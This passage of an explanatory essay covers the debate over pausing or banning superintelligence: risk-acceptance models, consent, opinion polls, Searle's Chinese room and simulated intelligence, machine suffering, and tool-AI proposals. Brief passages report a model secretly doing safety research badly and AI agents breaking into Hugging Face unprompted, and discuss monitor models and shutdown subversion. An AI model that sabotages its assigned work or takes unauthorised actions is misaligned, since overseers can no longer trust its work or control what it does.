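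In his second model the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the technology. Without AI, consumption grows 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. These are the highest extinction risks that a planner who counts everyone's wellbeing would accept:

| How fast extra consumption loses value | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, and lives twice as long |
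|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, doubling people's lives raises the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units", so the gain does not shrink as people get richer. At γ = 1, a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and treats the top row as a warning about that value. If he is right to prefer higher values, infinite wealth alone justifies a risk of a few per cent at most, and a larger risk would have to be justified by medical advances.

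In this model, caring more about the future can lower or raise the risk of extinction a planner would accept. If superintelligence brings only wealth, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk to 0.9 per cent with γ = 3. If it also doubles lifespans, the same change raises the acceptable risk to 91 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. But the 91 per cent figure compares adopting the technology now with never adopting it. If later generations could still have longer lives after a delay, they would gain nothing from haste. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait while safety work can still lower the risk, and that calculations like his would apply only afterwards.

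Houlden's summary and extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, looked at such pauses, and a correction he added in August 2025 illustrates how fragile the results are. An error in his code had produced a result that was best only among nearby options. With the error fixed, a pause was optimal in cases where his table had none.

### Unknown odds and irreversible mistakes

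Nobody knows the true values of the numbers that go into these models. Jones calls his yearly extinction risks "completely made up" and uses them to show how the answer changes with the risk. With γ = 1, people should run AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, but switch it off at once if it is 2 per cent. Experts' estimates of the total risk differ by much more than a factor of two, as the forecasts from inside the AI companies show. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) chose 15 per cent for their model of competition between states. They drew on surveys in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction was about 5 per cent and the chance of some bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent.

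The delay formula is not very sensitive to p, the risk of extinction. If p is 5 per cent, a year's delay must cut the risk by 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, and if p is 50 per cent, by about 0.4. The choice depends much more on how much a year of work improves safety, which nobody has measured. The work might even reduce safety, since GPT-6 Astra secretly did safety research badly when its predecessor had not. Someone could therefore accept all of Bostrom's arithmetic and still not know whether to wait one year or ten.

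Testing could reduce the uncertainty. In one of Bostrom's models, the decision-maker starts without knowing whether the risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or one of five values between. Each time safety work removes another fifth of the risk, researchers run a test that a dangerous system is likely to fail and a safe one to pass. The best plan is to follow a rule, such as launching after enough passes, rather than fix a date in advance. In most cases the rule leads to a launch within a year or two, or later if the system keeps failing. The tests cannot reliably tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Bostrom notes that they have no value unless the people in charge are willing to act on them. Someone who would launch at any risk below 97 per cent, and who never considers waiting, would almost never change their mind because of a test.

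Extinction is permanent, so people who expect to learn more have a reason to start with a pause, which they can later reverse, even if the gamble looks slightly favourable today. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if some of its harms are irreversible.

Waiting also does irreversible harm to the people who die in the meantime. Bostrom adds that a pause may itself be hard to reverse. People who always have a reason to put off the launch for another year might never launch, and a strict worldwide ban would leave no country free to show that the technology was safe. A rule to always avoid irreversible harm therefore cannot settle the question, because launching and waiting both break it. The rule still supports delay for anyone who counts future people, because extinction, unlike the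 deaths of individuals, ends the species.

Klotz argues for caution without estimating a probability. He holds that people who create a new kind of intelligent being are responsible for making sure it can flourish, and that this duty is stronger because it is uncertain whether general intelligence is good for those who have it. The models above give no weight to the machines' interests.

### Whether anyone may take the gamble for others

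Nobody could opt out of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery. If a company launched it at a 10 per cent risk of extinction, the expected number of deaths would be about 820 million, roughly ten times the death toll of the Second World War, and almost none of those people would have had a say. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Senator Sanders making a similar complaint about AI in general, telling a forum in Washington that the public has had "virtually no input" into it.

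Societies impose risks on people who have not individually agreed to them, such as when aircraft fly over houses or power stations pollute the air. People mostly tolerate this because the risk to each person is tiny, those who bear it usually share the benefits, and governments can change the rules. A 10 per cent risk of death is far too high to meet the first condition, and the third would not be met either if the machine could not be switched off.

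People's interests differ, as Bostrom himself stresses, so the gamble may not raise everyone's life expectancy. Some people could therefore think clearly and still reject it. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to every life. An 80-year-old with 9 years left gains by going ahead at any risk below 69 per cent, while a 10-year-old with 70 years left gains only if the risk is below 22 per cent. The sick have more reason to hurry than the healthy. The poor have more reason than the rich, since by Jones's reckoning extra consumption is worth more to them. Bostrom argues that a society which gives priority to the worst off should therefore launch earlier. Many grandparents would refuse the bargain for the sake of their grandchildren, though he expects younger people's concern for their parents to roughly balance this.

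A ban also imposes a possible loss on people without their consent. A person dying of cancer in 2035 might have lived if others had been allowed to build the AI. Many moral traditions treat exposing someone to a new danger as worse than failing to rescue them. This distinction would favour a ban if the ban only failed to rescue people, but it also uses the law to stop others from trying to build the cure. Requiring everyone's consent would therefore forbid both launching the AI and banning it.

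The remaining option is collective consent, through elections, treaties or something like the "strong public buy-in" that the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence demanded. It is unclear whose consent would be enough, since an American majority could not agree on behalf of Nigerians, who would run the same risk. One reply in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that governments already give little weight to distant generations and foreigners, but this does not show that foreigners have consented to the risk.

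### What opinion polls show

American polls consistently find that most people think AI is moving too fast. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey, published in October, in which 64 per cent of adults chose "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey of 17–23 February in which 63 per cent chose "too quickly", 19 per cent "about the right pace" and 2 per cent "too slowly", and 16 per cent were not sure. The alarming news of the summer and autumn seems to have barely changed this opinion.

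Answers about what to do vary far more, because they depend on the options offered. Public First asked 2,064 American adults online, on 13–15 September 2026, whether to pause AI development or continue it. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 48 per cent chose a pause, 31 per cent wanted to continue and 22 per cent did not know. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave adults four options. Only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would apparently prefer something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found, in its own poll that month, that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

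Support was highest when a poll described a particular bill. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, told more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill by Sanders and Casar. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it, with 63 per cent support among Republicans. But the question, like the bill, combined a pause with a permanent ban. Voters who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both, so the result does not show how many want a permanent ban. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on 30 October that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligence.

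The gap between 30 and 68 per cent is far larger than the sampling error of a poll this size, which is two or three points. Fox News warns in the notes to its May 2026 poll that the wording and order of questions can influence results. In an earlier Fox poll, for example, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Few people will reject being careful, and the question had no option for being both careful and quick.

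Campaign groups have a further reason to choose wording that favours their position. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June, found that 86 per cent favoured a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Support might be lower if the question mentioned a drawback to the off switch. But support can still be high when a drawback is mentioned. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development.

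Judging consent across the world requires polls from outside the United States. In Russia, an online survey of 1,800 adults on 3–6 November 2026 asked whether fears that AI will escape human control are justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18 per cent called them definitely justified, 41 per cent rather justified and 31 per cent exaggerated. Concern rose with age, from 49 per cent of those under 30 to 68 per cent of those over 60, whereas in the AP-NORC survey the young were more worried. If people followed their own interests as Bostrom calculates them, we would expect the reverse of the Russian pattern, since the old have the most to gain from moving quickly.

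These pollsters did not ask people what chance of extinction they would accept for a longer life. Majorities for slowing down are evidence against the claim that the public has accepted the risk, but they do not show how the same people would answer if told that a delay might deprive their parents of a cure.

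## Simulated intelligence and genuine intelligence

Many people who want AI to slow down also want to keep using it. A proposal to ban genuine machine intelligence but allow machines that only simulate it seems to satisfy both wishes. The phrase "simulated intelligence" comes from philosophy and commentary, and it does not seem to appear in any bill or draft treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, targets artificial superintelligence. A law that exempted simulated intelligence would have to distinguish it from genuine intelligence, and philosophers have disagreed about that distinction for more than forty years.

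### Searle's Chinese room

The Berkeley philosopher John Searle gave the distinction its best-known form in 1980 and restated it for general readers in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990). He used "strong AI" for the view that a computer running the right program literally has a mind, and "weak AI" for the more cautious view that computer models help people study the mind, as they help people study the weather. A program could plan wars better than any general and still be weak AI if it did not understand what a war was.

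To refute strong AI, Searle imagined himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols. He knows no Chinese, but he has a rule book in English that tells him which symbols to hand out when people outside hand symbols in. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. When someone passes in a question that means "What's your favourite colour?", he follows the rules and passes back an answer that means he prefers blue but also likes green. The people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer also only handles symbols according to rules, so Searle concluded that it cannot understand Chinese merely by running a program.

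The argument has three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal, which means that they operate on symbols without regard to what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about an election is about that election.
3. Handling symbols according to rules is not enough to give them meaning.

If all three premises are true, running a program is not enough to have a mind. The Chinese room thought experiment supports the third premise, which most critics attack.

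Searle added that a simulation of a thing does not do what the thing does. In 1980 he wrote that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave them drenched, and in 1990 that nobody could run a car on a simulation of burning petrol. He held that brains produce minds through their particular biochemistry, so a perfect simulation of a brain would copy the pattern of its activity without producing a mind.

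John Searle accepted that machines can think, because he regarded people as biological machines that think. He thought someone might build a thinking machine out of other materials, but it would need whatever power brains have to produce minds, and it could not get that power from its program alone.

The philosopher John Haugeland illustrated the difference with diamonds. Cubic zirconia is a simulated diamond because it looks like diamond but is a different substance. A laboratory-grown diamond is synthetic but still real. Haugeland therefore used "synthetic intelligence" for real intelligence that people have made. A jeweller can tell zirconia from diamond by measuring how well the stone conducts heat, but nobody has an instrument that can tell simulated intelligence from real intelligence.

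### Replies to Searle

The most common reply to Searle is that although the man in the room does not understand Chinese, the whole system, which includes the man, the rules and the baskets, does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. His critics can reply that the man's head would then hold two minds, one that speaks English and one that speaks Chinese, and that the first need not know what the second is thinking. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the debate has been heated but inconclusive.

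The story may also be convincing partly because nobody can imagine it properly. A large language model may perform a hundred billion or more arithmetic operations to produce each fragment of text. A man doing one operation a second would need over 3,000 years per fragment, so our sense of what he would understand is unreliable.

Some critics proposed putting the program in a robot with a camera and limbs, to connect its symbols to real things. Searle replied by putting the room inside the robot, where the camera would only send him more symbols. Paul and Patricia Churchland argued in 1990 that the room is nothing like a brain, in which billions of cells work at once. Searle then imagined a gymnasium full of men who speak only English, each doing the work of a small part of a brain, and saw no understanding there either. He pointed out that one processor can compute, step by step, anything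 that many processors can compute together. So if his argument works, it also covers neural networks, including today's language models.

Another reply is that a good enough simulation of thinking is thinking. A simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated calculation gives a real answer. In Dennett's comparison, a chemically perfect copy of Château Latour is still a fake, because a wine is a Latour only if it comes from that vineyard, whereas vodka is vodka whoever makes it. Some parts of intelligence are clearly like vodka, since a proof that passes a computer check is a proof whether a person or a machine found it. Pain is a harder case, because a perfect imitation of it might not involve anyone feeling pain.

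### The dispute over names in 2026

Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake", Common Dreams reported. He signed an order to that effect a week later. In the order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, he asserts that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate" parts of human intelligence. But the order gives "super intelligence" federal law's existing definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order changes the government's vocabulary, but federal law covers the same technologies unless Congress amends it.

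In October Trump went further and announced that his administration would soon ban the term "artificial intelligence" in official documents "and everything else". IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) notes that the order does not bind companies, newspapers or the public. Even federal agencies have not fully complied. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms on the same government web pages, and reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". On 4 December Trump conceded that the technology "might be too super" at times.

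In *No, It's Not "Super Intelligence"*, an article for the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, Sammons (2026) answered that "artificial" was accurate all along. He wrote that AI mimics human intelligence so well that it can seem as if someone is there, but that it has only "simulated intelligence". He thinks calling it "super" wrongly suggests that machines have an actual intelligence better than ours, and that this misunderstanding could have dire consequences. But Sammons and Trump were describing the same products, and neither name changes what those products can do. The official abbreviation, SI, could also stand for Haugeland's "synthetic intelligence" or Sammons's "simulated intelligence".

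The linguist Emily Bender rejects both words in "artificial intelligence". Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has been a marketing device since John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a 1955 grant proposal. She writes that it has never referred to one coherent set of technologies, and people now apply it to chess programs, transcription software and systems that predict the shapes of proteins. McCarthy and his colleagues had themselves proposed only a simulation, conjecturing that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to "simulate it".

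Bender's claim that these are all separate, purpose-built systems is out of date, since a single language model can now translate, write software and prove theorems. But her warning that discussions of AI risk incoherence without a working definition applies directly to a ban. A law against "artificial intelligence" might ban transcription software but not a dangerous system that its maker called something else.

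At the opposite extreme, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that artificial general intelligence already exists. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their reasoning that people judge one another's intelligence from behaviour and should judge machines in the same way. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation and basic literacy; expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. The four found that leading models had met the first two. The proofs of autumn 2026 arguably meet the third, at least in mathematics.

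The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected, in the discussion under the Daily Nous article, that behaviour cannot show whether something is intelligent. A large enough table that listed a good response to every possible input would behave intelligently without being intelligent. Nobody could build such a table, because twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10^80 sequences, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin answered that the size does not matter, because the example shows that good output does not guarantee intelligence. He added that the origin of the output is also evidence. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but not in a shop that may also stock skilful imitations.

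Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, similarly objects that engineers designed language models to produce the signs by which people recognise thought, so those signs no longer prove much. He prefers to say that a model behaves "as if" it knows the law. But he accepts that the distinction hardly matters for some tasks, such as coding, where the code either runs or does not.

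The dispute would have legal consequences if a government banned AGI without defining it carefully. If the four researchers are right, the ban would outlaw products already on sale. The companies could use Salvaggio's view to argue in court that these products only behave as if they were intelligent.

### Whether the distinction could support a ban

A law that banned genuine intelligence and allowed simulated intelligence would not make anyone safer by drawing that distinction. If Searle is right, no computer gets understanding from its program, so the law would permit every program, including one that set off an intelligence explosion. It would ban only machines with the brain's power to produce a mind, which nobody knows how to build. If Searle's critics are right, a system that performs well enough is genuinely intelligent, so the law would ban systems above some level of performance.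 Legislators would do better to write that level into the law directly.

In his argument for the singularity, Chalmers wrote that systems with apparently superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent or conscious.

Simulations can do harm, although Searle's examples can suggest otherwise. A simulated storm wets nobody because its output is numbers, but a simulated planner's output is a plan, which people or other machines can carry out. Programs that simulate drivers move robotaxis every day. If a program sends a bank the right codes, the money moves, even if nothing in the program understands what money is. None of this contradicts Searle, who was arguing about whether programs have minds and never denied that a program without one could perform well.

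A machine that wants nothing may still be unsafe, because a system can pursue a goal without wanting it in Searle's sense. A chess program defends its king without fear, and its lack of fear does not make it easier to beat. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that a language model has no concept of truth and that phrases such as "rogue agency" distort the debate about OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face. However, the intrusion was the same whether or not the agents understood what they were doing.

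An inspector could not measure whether a system genuinely understands. Searle designed the Chinese room so that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's, so no test of behaviour can separate simulated from genuine understanding. Reading the program would not help, because in Searle's view no program is enough for understanding. Asking the system would be even less reliable, because developers can train a model to write that it understands nothing, and a law that exempted simulations would give them a reason to do so.

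The bill by Sanders and Casar avoids these difficulties. According to Common Dreams, it defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human "performance and capabilities" across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders's office adds that a new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. A regulator could test for these abilities without a theory of the mind. People who want governments to allow "simulated intelligence" may really want limits on a system's scope or autonomy, which are also easier to check.

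The distinction is more useful for deciding which jobs to give a machine. Salvaggio gives the example of a lonely person who feels consoled by a model while becoming more isolated. The model can say what a good friend would say without providing a friend's company, so the similarity of its answers does not show that it can do a friend's job. A health regulator could reasonably take this into account when deciding whether to approve a machine as a therapist. But a system that cannot do a friend's job could still be very good at hacking.

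### Machines that might suffer

The distinction between simulated and real minds matters far more for how people may treat machines. Running a machine that only simulates pain hurts nobody, but if the machine really feels pain, a company that runs a million copies hurts a million beings. People who think that a good enough simulation of a mind is a mind therefore have the most reason to worry, while those who agree with Searle have little reason to worry about anything that is only software.

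In 2021 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argued that a being suffers only if it is conscious, has a sense of itself, experiences some of its states as bad, and cannot help taking those states as real. A machine that met these conditions could be copied far faster than any animal can breed. Chan and colleagues estimated that one company's chips could run about 20 million AI researchers. If there were a 1 per cent chance that such systems suffered, the expected number of victims would be 200,000, though the real number would probably be either zero or 20 million.

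One objection to Metzinger's moratorium is that there is no agreed test for consciousness. Whether a developer "knowingly risks" creating it depends on which theory is right, and the moratorium might cover every large model under some theories and none under others. It might also forbid the experiments that could show which theory is right. Metzinger intended to refine the moratorium as knowledge improved, but that would be slow if the most informative research were illegal.

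Some people also find it strange to protect hypothetical machines when farmers kill tens of billions of animals a year, most of which can almost certainly suffer. That is a reason to treat animals better, but it doesn't justify creating new victims. The comparison also supports Metzinger in one respect, because animal farming is an example of how hard it is to end a harmful practice once an industry depends on it.

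Beckers argues in *AAAI* that people who take superintelligence seriously should support a ban on conscious AI. They already believe that a machine can have one human mental property, intelligence, to a degree far beyond the human. If machines can also suffer, he argues, it would be arbitrary to assume that their suffering must stop at the human level. He calls the possible result "supersuffering", and it could happen by accident, through an unnoticed bug. In a mind that ran a million times faster than ours, a fault lasting one minute would feel like nearly two years of pain. Suffering also adds up across copies more readily than intelligence does, since two identical systems in pain would double the total pain but may be no cleverer than one.

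Beckers considers three possible justifications for taking the risk. The first is that everything people do might cause extreme suffering in the distant future, since even a cure for cancer might save a future dictator. He replies that no acceptable policy could rule out extreme human suffering, whereas people could certainly prevent machine suffering by never trying to build such machines. The second is that machines might also feel extreme pleasure. Beckers answers that avoiding suffering matters more than creating pleasure. His example is a button that is equally likely to break one stranger's leg or heal another's, which most people would not press. The third is that the benefits to humanity would outweigh the risk, which he also rejects.

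The weakest step is the inference from superhuman intelligence to superhuman suffering. Machines already outperform people at many intellectual tasks, which is direct evidence for greater than human intelligence, but nobody has shown that a machine can suffer at all. This is a reason to treat the two differently, though Beckers says there is none. His answer about pleasure is also awkward, because parents risk creating suffering whenever they have a child. The same reasoning would count against having children if he didn't assume that humanity must not stop having them altogether.

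Anyone who accepts the calculations that favour launching superintelligence early will find the third justification hard to dismiss. If 62 million people die each year and conscious machines could save many of them, a small chance of machine suffering might be worth accepting. That would depend on how many machines there were and how badly they might suffer, and nobody can estimate either. But if systems without consciousness could do the same work, there would be no reason to take the risk. A ban on conscious AI would still allow those systems, so it would prevent a singularity only if superintelligence required consciousness.

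In an August 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, tried to avoid the question of what machines really feel by arguing that developers should not build AI that seems conscious. He saw no evidence that existing systems were conscious, but he thought that within two or three years developers could combine fluent language, a long memory, a distinct personality and claims about inner experience into a system that many people would believe was conscious. He feared that those people would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. Unlike consciousness, the appearance of consciousness is a matter of behaviour, so a regulator could test for it, for instance by checking whether a companion app ever pleads with its user not to leave.

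If a system did have experiences, however, training it never to mention them would hide the evidence, and people might go on hurting it without knowing. AI companies also have an interest in denying that their products have feelings, because they could not freely copy, sell and delete a being with rights. People readily see minds in machines, and some even name their robot vacuum cleaners, so Suleyman's rule might reduce the confusion without ending it. Letting models talk freely about their feelings would not settle whether they have any, because they learned to talk about feelings from text that people wrote.

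## Narrow and tool AI as the permitted alternative

Most people who want to stop superintelligence would still like to keep AI software that reads medical scans, translates text or predicts the shapes of proteins. To do that, they need to know which part of a powerful AI system makes it dangerous and whether engineers can leave it out. The main proposals disagree about which part it is.

### What to leave out

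In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks AI is most dangerous when a single system is highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable. He would prohibit a system that had all three properties at the level of the best humans, unless its makers could one day show that people could control it. He would allow a self-driving car that can only drive, a question-answering system that knows more than any expert but does nothing until asked, and a personal assistant that runs errands by itself but is no cleverer than the person it works for. He would require more precautions for systems that come closer to having all three properties.

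Two caps on computation back up this rule. The total computation behind any AI output could not exceed 10^27 operations, and no system could run at more than 10^20 operations a second. Companies would have to report any model above a hundredth of either cap. With chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, the training cap allows 200,000 chips to run for 58 days, and the running cap allows 100,000 chips to work at once. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, nobody had trained a model with 10^27 operations. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, so the caps would hardly affect narrow AI.

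Companies that built a system with all three properties would also face strict liability, which means paying for any harm it did even if they had been careful. They could return to ordinary liability by showing that the system was small, weak, narrow or passive.

If a large model needs a trillion operations per token, a system at the running cap could do the work of about 17 million researchers, by Chan and colleagues' estimate of a researcher's daily tokens, so this cap alone would not prevent an intelligence explosion. The training cap, which limits how capable such a system could be, would become less effective over time. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the same happened with the most capable models, after five years a developer could achieve with 10^25 operations what now takes 10^27, and would barely have to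 report the work. Aguirre calls his figures starting points and accepts that governments might have to lower them.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed building many separate AI services instead of a single general mind. Each service would have a bounded task, limited time and computing power, and a product to deliver. To plan a hospital, one service might draw up several designs, others might estimate their costs and look for faults, and a person would then choose. Together the services could do whatever an AGI could do, but none would need a lasting goal of its own.

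Drexler's proposal excludes open-ended agents but allows rapid progress, because designing better AI is itself a series of bounded tasks. He regarded this as an advantage, since companies could automate AI research without building an agent that improves itself. This helps against the danger of a machine with its own aims, but not against the danger of progress too fast to steer, because in the growth model research effort has the same effect whether agents or services supply it.

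Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning ways to act on the world. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent but have no goals, and would do nothing but estimate how likely an answer is to be true. One part of it would generate theories that explain the data, and another would average over those theories to answer questions. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and a drug has a 40 per cent chance of damaging the liver under one and no chance under the other. The Scientist AI would report a 20 per cent chance, whereas an ordinary model might settle on one theory and sound certain.

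Today's language models learn to continue text written by people, and people have goals. The Scientist AI would instead treat the sentence "this drug is safe" as evidence that a manufacturer wrote it, and would have to work out whether the manufacturer did so because it was true or to sell the drug. Its developers would also never reward it for what happened after it gave an answer. Otherwise a system that forecast bank runs could improve its score by predicting one alarmingly enough to cause it.

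In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the share of dangerous predictors among all those that fit the data equally well, multiplied by the factor by which training could raise that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make such predictors a thousand times more common, the chance would be at most one in a million. They expect the share to be tiny because a predictor that helped to bring about a catastrophe would have to understate the danger in many mutually consistent answers, and nothing in its training would push it to do so.

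Nobody has measured either number, so the argument is a good reason to build and test such a system but little evidence that one would be safe. The argument also leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and any agent that people build on top of the predictor. The step that separates facts from claims has a list of requirements but no algorithm yet that meets them.

A Scientist AI could also be superintelligent. Bengio and his colleagues hope it would help people find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible. Aguirre's rule would allow a superintelligent Scientist AI if it stayed passive and within the caps, but a law that banned any system with superintelligent performance might not.

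### Drug discovery with and without agents

Drug discovery shows what people would give up by stopping at each level of AI.

| Step | Structure predictor | Non-acting scientific model | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a protein to target | No | Ranks the options | Chooses |
| Work out its shape | Yes | Estimates it, or uses a predictor's result | Runs a structure predictor |
| Design molecules that bind to it | Checks people's designs | Proposes and ranks designs | Designs them, often with specialist software |
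| Choose the next experiment | No | Recommends one | Chooses one |
| Make and test the molecules | No | No | Yes, through a robotic laboratory |
| Learn from the results | No | Yes, once people enter them | Yes, and starts the next round |
| Test the drug in patients | No | No | No |

A structure predictor saves chemists months of laboratory work on a protein's shape, but people must come up with all the ideas. Many drugs fail because blocking the protein does not help the patient, or because the drug does damage elsewhere in the body, and chemists can learn little about either problem from the protein's shape.

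A scientific model that does not act could help with both problems. Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle in which the model weighs competing theories, recommends the experiment that would best tell them apart, and updates the theories after people have run it. The model needs no goal in the world to choose the experiment. Suppose two theories of how a drug works are equally likely, and a test on cells would come out positive nine times in ten if the first is true and one time in ten if the second is. A positive result raises the probability of the first theory from 50 to 90 per cent. A test equally likely to come out positive under both theories would teach nothing, so the model would never recommend it.

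Stopping here is slower, because someone has to carry out each round. OpenAI removed that person by connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed batches of experiments, the robots ran them, and the results went back to the model, for six rounds in all. According to The Decoder, the cost of making a test protein fell from 698 to 422 dollars a gram. With only six rounds, people could have carried the results back and forth, adding perhaps a day each time, but over a thousand rounds the same delay would add almost three years.

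Agents can also take over the design work. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that two Claude models designed small proteins to attach to 15 targets. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 attached, and 14 of the targets had at least one design that worked. People made none of the design decisions, and the models installed and ran the specialist software themselves.

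Trials in patients make the speed difference between agents and non-acting models less important. Suppose that finding a drug takes four years and testing it in people takes eight. An agent that found the drug in six months would cut the total from 12 years to eight and a half. A non-acting model that needed 18 months, because people ran the experiments, would cut it to nine and a half. The extra year would lead to more deaths, but the proportional difference is much smaller than in the laboratory. The bigger gain would come from predicting which drugs will fail, which a system can do without acting.

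### Why tools become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that nobody would stop at tools for long. One reason is that agents are more profitable. If one bank's software suggests trades for a person to approve and another's makes them in milliseconds, the second bank will win most of the business. The other reason is that agents learn better. A tool learns from the data people give it, while an agent can try something, see what happens, and then try whatever would teach it most. It can also decide how to use its computing time, for example by working longer on the hard part of a problem.

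Events have mostly supported him. At Anthropic, AI took over a fast-growing share of research and development work during 2026, with only high-level supervision. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) reports that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder, has begun to experiment with AI in science, and describes systems that propose experiments, run them in automated laboratories and start again. According to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026), even the research of LawZero, the nonprofit that develops the Scientist AI, is moving towards agents built on its predictor, although its safety argument does not cover them.

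Bengio's design partly addresses Gwern's point about learning, because a model without goals can still work out which experiment would be most informative. It does not address his point about money, but Gwern was describing what companies do when nothing stops them, so his argument supports having a rule rather than trusting them to stay with tools voluntarily. A law could remove the commercial advantage of agents, which is the purpose of Aguirre's liability scheme. Suppose an agent saved a company 10 million dollars a year but carried a 2 per cent yearly risk of a billion-dollar judgement. The expected cost would be 20 million dollars a year, so the company would do better with a tool. Liability fails for the worst harms, because no company can pay damages greater than its assets and nobody could sue after an extinction. Aguirre therefore relies on caps and licences to prevent them.

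A harder problem is that anyone with a capable enough tool can turn it into an agent. They can ask it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again, and a short program can automate all of this. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the danger and propose that a second copy of the Scientist AI estimate how harmful each answer would be and block the dangerous ones. This could work while the provider runs both copies, but someone who stole the model could run it without the second copy. Aguirre also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous.

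A rule against agents therefore has to control who can access powerful tools. It would also come late. Aguirre wrote that autonomy lagged behind the other abilities of AI, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face 16 months later were general and capable, and nobody had told them to break in. A strict reading of his rule might now require companies to withdraw products, which they would resist far more than promising not to build them.

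### Where narrow AI ends

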